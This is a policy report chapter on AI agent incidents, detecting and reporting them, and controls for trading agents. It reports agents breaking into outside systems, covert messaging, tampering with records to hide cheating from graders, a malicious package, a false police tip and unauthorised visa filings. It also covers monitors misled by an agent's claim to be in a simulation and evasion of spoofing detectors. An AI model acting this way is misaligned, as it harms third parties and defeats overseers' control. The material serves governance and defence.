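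Public money for resilience may be slow to arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, all of which the US federal government handles badly, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. This helps explain why politicians are drawn to restrictions even where resilience would achieve more.

### When there may be nothing left to recover

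Restoring a backup cannot undo a death. Short warned that damage to the natural world might pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, and learning by trial and error is useless if the first error is irreversible. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, so the disagreement is about how often such cases arise and whether anyone can recognise them in time.

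Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, tries to apply resilience to the worst cases, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Most research on such incidents is about preventing them, but he argues that governments also need plans for responding once one has begun.

When people can still regain control, the plan depends on how they lost it. If agents got out of control by accident, such as by competing for electricity faster than people can intervene, automatic cut-offs may be enough, because the trouble ends when the agents can no longer affect one another. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials need a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from isolating particular computers to shutting down networks and, in the extreme case, the power supply. They must also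 remove the threat before reconnecting anything, since the system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

No response plan can help where control would be impossible to regain, so Gruetzemacher wants to change the conditions beforehand. Equipment could reject dangerous commands unless a person had approved them with a cryptographic key, and power stations could have physical switches that only people can operate. In the cost model, these measures turn an irreversible loss into a very large reversible one. He also recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly because officials will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can live through it.

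This is a partial answer. The physical controls are a form of prevention, since engineers must install them before anything goes wrong and they work by blocking an action. The most drastic shutdowns could themselves kill people who depend on powered medical equipment. For failures that spread from agent to agent, Jenkins and colleagues find that no containment tool is yet mature enough to rely on with confidence. They define resilience to include prevention, along with preparation, detection, recovery and adaptation. That definition seems right for catastrophes, because a government that cut spending on prevention to fund recovery might never get the chance to recover.

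## Who finds out that an agent has done harm, and who is told

An engineer can't reverse a harm that nobody has noticed, and a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused a loss has nobody to sue. Prevention also depends on noticing harm, because companies learn which safeguards are weak partly by studying their failures. The incidents of 2026 are useful for studying how quickly harm comes to light, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published dated accounts of what they had missed. These accounts are self-reported and cover only the incidents the companies eventually found.

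### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It didn't yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

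OpenAI published its own account in a technical report in August. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. On 20 July, nine days after the first serious breach, Hugging Face learned from OpenAI that OpenAI's models were probably involved. OpenAI told the public the next day.

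OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages through a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity. Responders linked it to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents then overloaded the store, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July failure hadn't known about the agents' messaging or understood its significance.

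OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the model mainly responsible. Some of the harm could not be repaired, because replacing passwords could not restore the secrecy of the four private code repositories the agents had downloaded from Hugging Face.

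### Intrusions the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By Friday it had found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On Monday it notified the three organisations affected and the contractor that had built the tests. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

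One of the three intrusions also affected bystanders. A Claude model published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside machines installed and ran it within about an hour. The library's automatic security checks then removed the package. But Anthropic learned what its model had done only from the July search, and then gave the library's staff the details.

The fourth intrusion dated from January, but Anthropic's own search missed it. The company found it in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe. It is uncomfortable for a company to rely on its own model to investigate related models, but a person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts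 and working 1,800 hours a year would have needed 85 years.

By September, Anthropic had notified everyone it knew to be affected. It had also started work on repairs with the two organisations it reached in July. In the case it considered the most serious, the model had gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. (The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in one of its own tests.)

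### A false police tip and twenty visa applications

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real, unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the police system's notification email went to spam, and neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

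Claude models had also filed 20 applications for temporary visas on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic was already searching for intrusions when the August applications were filed, but its July search had covered only cybersecurity tests.

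Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and published its account on 9 October. It also switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Little else needed repair, mainly because of luck. If a detective had read the tip, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned an innocent person.

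| Incident | Who discovered it | Time until the victim knew whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face found the attack, and OpenAI later identified its own agents | 9 days |
| Three Claude intrusions, from April | Anthropic, searching old records | Three to four months for the oldest |
| Fourth Claude intrusion, January | Anthropic, preparing for an outside review | About seven months |
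| False police tip, July | Anthropic, in its test logs | About 11 weeks |
| Visa applications, May and August | Anthropic, reviewing transcripts | Four to five months for the oldest |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed the harm on its own. The others depended on a developer that had kept detailed records and decided to search them. Many deployers keep less. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have had none left from January when it looked in August.

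### From an alert to a halt

The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June received an alert and connected it to the right test, but escalation failed because nobody with the power to stop the test concluded that they should.

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts a general US government framework for managing AI risk so that it covers agents. It recommends that organisations define in advance who is responsible for an agent, when people can intervene, how they escalate a problem and how they shut the agent down. It also recommends closer oversight of more autonomous agents. The profile is voluntary guidance, and each organisation has to turn it into rules that someone can follow at any hour.

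Such rules need to define what triggers an alert, such as an agent contacting a system outside its task or spending more than a set amount. They also need to name the person who receives the alert, and a substitute in case that person is asleep. They should state who may halt the agent without asking anyone else, and set a deadline after which the agent stops automatically if nobody has responded.

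Companies usually sort alerts into tiers so that they don't call a manager about every oddity. At the Leeds travel company, a failed booking might go in the lowest tier, for a clerk to review the next morning. An unusually large order could go straight to the clerk on duty, who has ten minutes to approve it or pause the agent. If the agent tried to use a payment card without permission, the software could cut off its access at once and telephone the manager. Any clerk should be able to pause the agent, since a mistaken pause causes only a short delay. Only the manager should be able to restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the harm, as happened at OpenAI after 7 July.

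OpenAI has since adopted similar rules for its research. Its monitors examine the agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. A new protocol will specify who decides to halt an agent, who notifies the people affected and who approves a restart.

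The 30-minute rule reverses the assumption behind the 27 June decision to continue the test because nobody saw a clear need to stop it. The rule would also have saved time on 19 July, when responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

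OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so it would probably be less effective in an unfamiliar one.

### When there are more alerts than reviewers

A monitor that flags more misconduct can lead people to find less of it if it also produces more false alerts than they can check. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 agent runs a day, ten of which are dangerous. It flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the harmless runs, which produces about 1,009 alerts. Ten reviewers who spend ten minutes on each alert can check 450 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If they check alerts in random order, they will find about four of the nine dangerous runs.

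A less sensitive monitor might catch only six dangerous runs but wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers would receive about 106 alerts and have time to check them all, so they would find all six dangerous runs. The more sensitive monitor is the better choice only if the company hires more reviewers or finds a reliable way to rank the alerts.

Most companies will use another AI model for the ranking, as Anthropic did with its 9.2 million transcripts, but the monitored agent's reasoning can mislead that model. Anthropic used the records of its intrusions to test new monitors that review agents' reasoning after the fact. These would have missed the malicious package, because the agent's claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was at risk. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A company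 should therefore have at least one trigger that doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, such as a connection to an unapproved address.

Pausing every flagged agent would protect the public until someone reviewed the alerts. But with the more sensitive monitor, it would also stop 1,000 harmless runs a day, some of them until the next day. A hospital or a bank might find that intolerable. As with human approval, it makes more sense to reserve automatic pauses for actions that could do serious or permanent damage.

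### Duties to report to an authority

Few laws require a company to tell anyone what its agent has done, and those that exist set very different thresholds.

| Rule | What companies must report | To whom, and how soon | Must they tell the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | The national market surveillance authority, within 15 days, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
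| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or another suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents at large developers of such models | The state, within 72 hours | No |
| White House directive, October 2026 | Rogue behaviour by AI products | The federal government, immediately | Unclear, though companies must remedy the harm |

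Article 73 counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must report the incident. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

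The duty in Article 73 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. A shopping or booking agent will often fall outside that category. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it has almost nothing to apply to until they take effect.

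A separate EU duty fits the 2026 break-ins better. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's accompanying code of practice suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within 5 days. But this duty applies to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

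California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's internal parameters and losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

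Only the last category might cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records to hide their cheating from the software grading them, but lawyers could dispute whether these attempts materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The false tip and the visa applications fall well short of the threshold, as does almost any loss to a shopper, a small business or a bank's customer.

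New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The main difference in reporting is New York's shorter deadline, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

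None of these deadlines would have revealed the 2026 harms much sooner, because each begins when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect it. Anthropic could have reported a seven-month-old intrusion and still met a 72-hour deadline. To speed up discovery, legislators would also have to require monitoring, and perhaps require companies to search their records when a competitor discloses a new kind of failure.

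### The White House directive

The federal government's demand is much broader than any of these laws. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. Five days later, in its first action, the task force responded to the visa applications by instructing AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour involving their products, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that companies must cooperate with law enforcement and that the task force called the requirement "not optional".

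The task force may have little power to enforce this. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the directive came with a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the administration specified neither penalties nor an enforcement process, according to *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (AiSeek, 2026). A statute such as SB 53, by contrast, defines an offence, sets a maximum fine and names the official who can sue. A large developer may well comply with the directive anyway, because it wants government contracts and good relations with regulators, but a small company selling agents from abroad has much less reason to.

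The Justice Department has since given companies another reason to take such demands seriously. On 3 December it issued guidance for federal prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence*. Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring of their effects and independent testing. Prosecutors generally consider compliance programmes when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. The guidance matters less when no crime has occurred, which may be the case when an agent breaks into a computer without anyone intending it to.

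The directive also needs a threshold. If a developer's models produce a billion outputs a day and 0.001% of them involve misconduct, reporting every case would mean 10,000 reports a day, and officials would face the same backlog as the reviewers with too many alerts. California's law has the opposite problem, since a state could go years without receiving a report while agents harmed thousands of people in small ways. A middle course would be to require a prompt report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, deceives a public authority or causes a loss above a modest sum, and to collect lesser cases in a quarterly summary.

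### Telling the victim

A report to an authority doesn't help a victim who never hears about it. Someone whose data an agent has copied can change passwords and watch for fraud, but only once they know it was copied.

The main existing duty to notify victims comes from data-breach law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must normally tell the data protection authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people concerned is high, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. Every US state has a law requiring organisations to notify people whose personal information has leaked.

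Data breach laws require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but it can't do so until it discovers one. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered hadn't noticed, so they couldn't have warned their customers before Anthropic called. The laws also cover only personal information, so they don't require anyone to tell a shop that an agent has cancelled its orders, or to tell the police that a witness is fictitious.

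The developer or deployer often has the best evidence of what an agent did, so it would make sense to require that company to tell any victim it can identify what the agent accessed or changed, when this happened and whom to contact. Anthropic identified its first three intrusions on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday, so a deadline of three working days looks achievable for a large company. Anthropic couldn't reach the third organisation at first. The authority should therefore receive a copy of each notice, because officials may have other ways to find a victim.

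A victim can be notified before the public is told. In its October account, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A short delay before publication can give a victim time to fix a flaw that other attackers might use.

### Does compulsory reporting discourage candour?

One argument against a legal duty to report failures is that companies may then decide not to look for them. A search like Anthropic's is expensive, and each intrusion it finds can lead to a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity. If reporting stayed voluntary, the argument goes, companies would investigate freely and share what they learn.

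The 2026 disclosures partly support this argument. Before the White House issued its directive, OpenAI and Anthropic published far more detail than any reporting law required. But OpenAI disclosed only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and Anthropic began its search only because of OpenAI's disclosure. Nobody knows how many other companies read the news and chose not to search.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they adopted notification laws. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. The benefit is modest, but it suggests that telling victims does some good even when a law can't force companies to detect breaches.

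Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found that fear of litigation changes how companies investigate breaches. Lawyers often direct the investigation so that its findings stay confidential, and sometimes tell technical experts not to write a full report. The company then learns less from its own breach, and other companies learn almost nothing. OpenAI also had outside lawyers retain experts, including CrowdStrike, although it later published a detailed technical report. The study is good evidence that lawsuits discourage candour, but weaker evidence against a duty to report, because victims can sue whether or not such a duty exists.

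Aviation has tried to combine voluntary reporting of mistakes with compulsory reporting of accidents. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The US government responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots didn't trust the aviation regulator with reports of their mistakes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must notify investigators of accidents immediately.

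Denmark went further in 2001 by requiring aviation staff to file confidential reports and protecting them from punishment when they did. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers were almost certainly being more honest about their mistakes, since the mistakes themselves are very unlikely to have increased sixtyfold. This shows that people will comply with a duty to report if the report itself can't be used to punish them.

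Aviation schemes are an imperfect model for AI companies because they mainly protect individual pilots and controllers, who risk losing their licences and have little to gain from hiding a fault in the system. An AI company may gain a great deal from hiding a fault in its product, and shielding it from claims would leave victims to bear the loss. It would be reasonable to protect an engineer who reports that she dismissed an alert, and to keep reports of near misses confidential, as California does by exempting reports under SB 53 from its public records law. If an agent has actually harmed someone, the company should have to tell that person, and the notice should not limit the person's right to sue.

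## Whether trading agents can be stopped in time

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours after an alert to stop their tests. A trading firm may have only minutes, because a faulty program can make thousands of trades before anyone finds the right person to call. US exchanges have therefore had automatic halts since 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell 23% in a one-day crash. Circuit breakers pause trading when prices cross a set threshold, and kill switches let a firm halt its own programs at once. Failures in 2010 and 2012 shaped many of the current rules.

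### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest point the Dow was about 9% below the previous day's close, but it recovered most of that loss within minutes.

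At 2.45 pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise. Most individual shares had no such pause, and enough buyers withdrew that shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required a fall of 20% that late in the day.

US regulators responded by lowering the market-wide thresholds and adding a pause for single stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down. It keeps a large stock from trading more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

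Pausing trading can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 stocks and funds, which made it harder for traders to value funds that held paused stocks.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled share orders for retail brokers. Before trading began on 1 August 2012, a technician had copied new software to seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software activated an old program that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The old program didn't track which customer orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and cost Knight over $460 million.

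Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made the old program run on those as well. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software enforced it.

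The market-wide circuit breaker was no help because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so the index barely moved. Only Knight or its trading partners could have recognised that the orders were a mistake. Regulators therefore require firms to have their own controls in addition to the exchanges'.

| Control | Who operates it | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | US exchanges | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Pauses all share trading for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |
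| Limit Up-Limit Down | US exchanges | A stock's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Pauses that stock for five minutes |
| Pre-trade limits (SEC Rule 15c3-5 in the US, RTS 6 in the EU) | The broker or trading firm | An order exceeds a set price, size or total exposure | Rejects the order |
| Kill switch (RTS 6) | The trading firm | The firm decides to stop | Cancels any or all orders that haven't yet executed |
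| Cancellation of erroneous trades | The exchange | A trade took place far from the going price | Reverses the trade |

A kill switch cancels waiting orders but doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would have avoided most of the loss but would still have owned shares it didn't want.

### Malfunction, manipulation and collusion

Knight's failure was a malfunction, which is the simplest case for a regulator. The SEC fined the firm $12 million under Rule 15c3-5, which required showing only that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that anyone had meant to disrupt the market. The SEC could bring the same case against a broker that let an AI agent trade without enforceable limits. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's markets regulator holds firms fully responsible for other companies' algorithms that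 they use, so a firm there can't avoid responsibility by buying the agent from someone else.

Manipulation is harder to prove. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them. For example, someone who wants to sell 100 shares at a higher price might post an order to buy 10,000. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells them the 100 shares and cancels the large order before anyone fills it.

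US law defines spoofing as making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it executes. The definition depends on intent because honest traders also cancel most of their orders as prices change. In 2015, in the first criminal trial for spoofing, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia after a programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

An agent told only to trade profitably might discover spoofing on its own. Prosecutors would then find no incriminating instruction, and the agent's own intent could not count because it is not a legal person. The agent's written reasoning might describe the scheme, but it is unreliable evidence. Investigators can't rely on rerunning the agent either, because, as Ren and colleagues point out, it may decide differently when given the same information.

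This gap resembles the one in US hacking law but is narrower. US rules against securities and futures fraud also cover recklessness, and a firm that ignores repeated warnings about its agent's orders may well be reckless. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation and Britain's version go further and ban orders likely to give a false or misleading signal. Regulators can impose civil penalties under these rules without proving that anyone meant to mislead, which makes the rules much better suited to agents. Criminal prosecution still generally requires intent.

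Legally, collusion depends mainly on whether the parties agreed. American and European competition law prohibits rivals from coordinating their prices but lets a firm set its own prices in response to theirs. If two firms' agents each learn that undercutting the other starts a costly price war, both may keep prices high without exchanging a promise. Their customers then pay as much as they would to a cartel, but there may be no agreement for a court to find.

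### One fake headline and 400 agents

Many agents can also cause a crash even when none of them has malfunctioned. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first measured how three language models trade. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each, and told it that it held 300 shares. Half the descriptions included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

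Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock priced at $100. Up to 800 agents each managed 300 shares for a retail investor and made a decision every four minutes, buying and selling as often as the real models had. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100 and sold whenever it rose above $100. The fake headline appeared after ten minutes.

Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on DeepSeek's model, it caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs. It did so in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300 or more. Results were similar for the other two models. With 400 agents, the price fell by almost 10% before recovering, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings, or about $1,560 each.

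Nobody had hacked the agents. Their orders to sell everything arrived within four minutes, faster than other traders could absorb them. Someone who had bet against the stock before inventing the headline would have profited from the crash. If prosecutors could find that person, they would have little trouble proving intent.

Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because it sets its price band around the stock's average price over the last five minutes, and that average was falling too. If a $100 stock drops to $94 in one second, the average is still about $100, so the price hits the bottom of the band at $95. If the stock falls steadily to $94 over four minutes, the average drops to $97.60 and the bottom of the band to $92.72, so trading continues.

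Pre-trade limits on credit or order size probably wouldn't have stopped the crash either, because each investor was selling a modest number of shares he already owned.

### Halts that don't wait for the model

Wang and Saxena also tested three controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. An order freeze blocks the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. Hard limits cap each agent's holding and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. The third stops an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. They tried the controls on the fake headline and on a second shock, a large sale by someone else that resembled the one in 2010. This table gives the average size of the largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

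| Controls | After the fake headline | After the large sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Checking a second source works perfectly against a false headline that nobody repeats, but it can fail if a second outlet copies the first, and it doesn't help when agents are reacting to prices. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex reached investors through a genuine news service and cut Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything when Wang and Saxena showed them a version of the press release.

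The effect of a limit depends heavily on what happens when an agent reaches it. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price has fallen by a set amount. When Wang and Saxena replaced their hard limit with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales triggered the next. A kill switch for a trading agent should therefore halt its trading and leave it holding its shares.

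The order freeze also interrupts normal trading. A fall of about a quarter of 1% could trigger it, and it halted 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times in a typical calm hour. A less sensitive setting reduced that to 1.5 halts and still prevented the crashes when combined with hard limits.

These halts have to be separate from the model because the model is slow. TradingAgents, a widely used academic design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision. But when DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, they deepened the crash after the large sale from 17.3% to 35.9%.

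Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. The designs are research prototypes, so companies that sell trading products may have added their own controls.

### How far to trust the simulation

The crash depends on hundreds of agents acting at nearly the same time. When each agent made decisions on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents. With 600 agents, it caused a crash in 97% of runs, so varied schedules raise the number of agents needed for a crash but don't remove the danger.

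The simulated stock was also thinly traded. Selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, which would be surprising for a company like Microsoft. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts the brokerage app Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those 1,500 agents would all have to own the same stock and respond to the news in the same way.

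Real agents may be harder to fool than the simulated ones. In AutoRedTrader, another experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, 69% of the fake news items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed its trade. But a real crash could also be deeper, because the simulated bargain hunters never withdrew, as many real buyers did in 2010.

The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how likely a crash is on a real exchange. The study is more convincing about how the controls work. A pause based on a moving average can miss a steady fall in any market, and the order freeze and hard limits worked in all 15 versions of the simulation.

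### Compliance without a clear conscience

An agent can also break conduct rules while doing a legitimate task. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted twelve minutes, and the agent could place orders once a minute. Some agents had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply. Others were market makers, which offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. Surveillance software looked for patterns typical of spoofing and for self-matches, in which an agent trades with itself.

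All the alerts were for self-matches, in which an agent trades with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without pre-trade checks, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Self-matches can make a market look busier than it is, but they can be accidental, and a US regulator would normally have to show that they were deliberate before treating them as illegal wash trades.

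Pre-trade checks removed every alert by rejecting any order that would have matched one of the agent's own. They also cut the amount Sonnet bought and sold as a market maker by about 15%. Most of that reduction seems avoidable, because only 16 of the 89 rejected orders would have been self-matches, while 63 broke a limit on how many prices the agent could quote at once.

The checks block the same activity that the self-match alarm is meant to detect, so a firm could easily take the absence of alerts as stronger evidence than it is. Nandi and colleagues also used a search program to find ways around the spoofing rules, and it evaded them by splitting large orders into small ones. A detector trained on past trading caught all 2,400 evasive sessions they tested, but it also flagged 15% of a large, honest market maker's sessions. A regulator that relied on it would have to investigate many innocent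 firms.

When the researchers asked Sonnet to devise the evasive strategies, it refused all 240 times. That is reassuring about Sonnet, at least with that one prompt, but a search program had already found such strategies without a language model.

TradeGauntlet's market is simpler than a real exchange and, like any such software, it detects patterns of orders rather than intentions, so its results are more useful for comparing controls than for estimating how often agents break the law.

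### Sellers that coordinate

Circuit breakers can't detect collusion, because prices that firms have agreed to keep high may be stable. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) looked for collusion in a simulated metals market with five AI sellers and five AI buyers. Both sides named prices in each of 30 rounds, and a trade took place when a buyer offered at least as much as a seller asked. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to every seller and $100 to every buyer, so the competitive price was $90.

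In some sessions the sellers could message one another. The researchers also tried adding an overseer that read the messages and could restrict them, and a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission any seller that didn't keep its profit margins healthy.

| Conditions | Average price of a trade |
|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 |
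| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 |

Sellers coordinated more when they could exchange messages, but this did buyers little harm. The average price was barely above the competitive level, and the margins of error with and without messages overlap. Sellers with messages also made less profit on average than sellers without them, although that difference is uncertain too.

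Pressure from the chief executive had a much larger effect, cutting a buyer's average gain per lot from $9.48 to $3.74. Once the sellers were under that pressure, the overseer made almost no difference. A regulator investigating high prices should therefore ask to see the goals each firm gave its agents, as well as the agents' messages to one another.

Competition authorities also know how to use messages in which rivals discuss prices as evidence. Coordination without messages would be harder to deal with, but sellers without messages didn't keep their asking prices above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which other kinds of learning algorithm kept prices above that level without messages.

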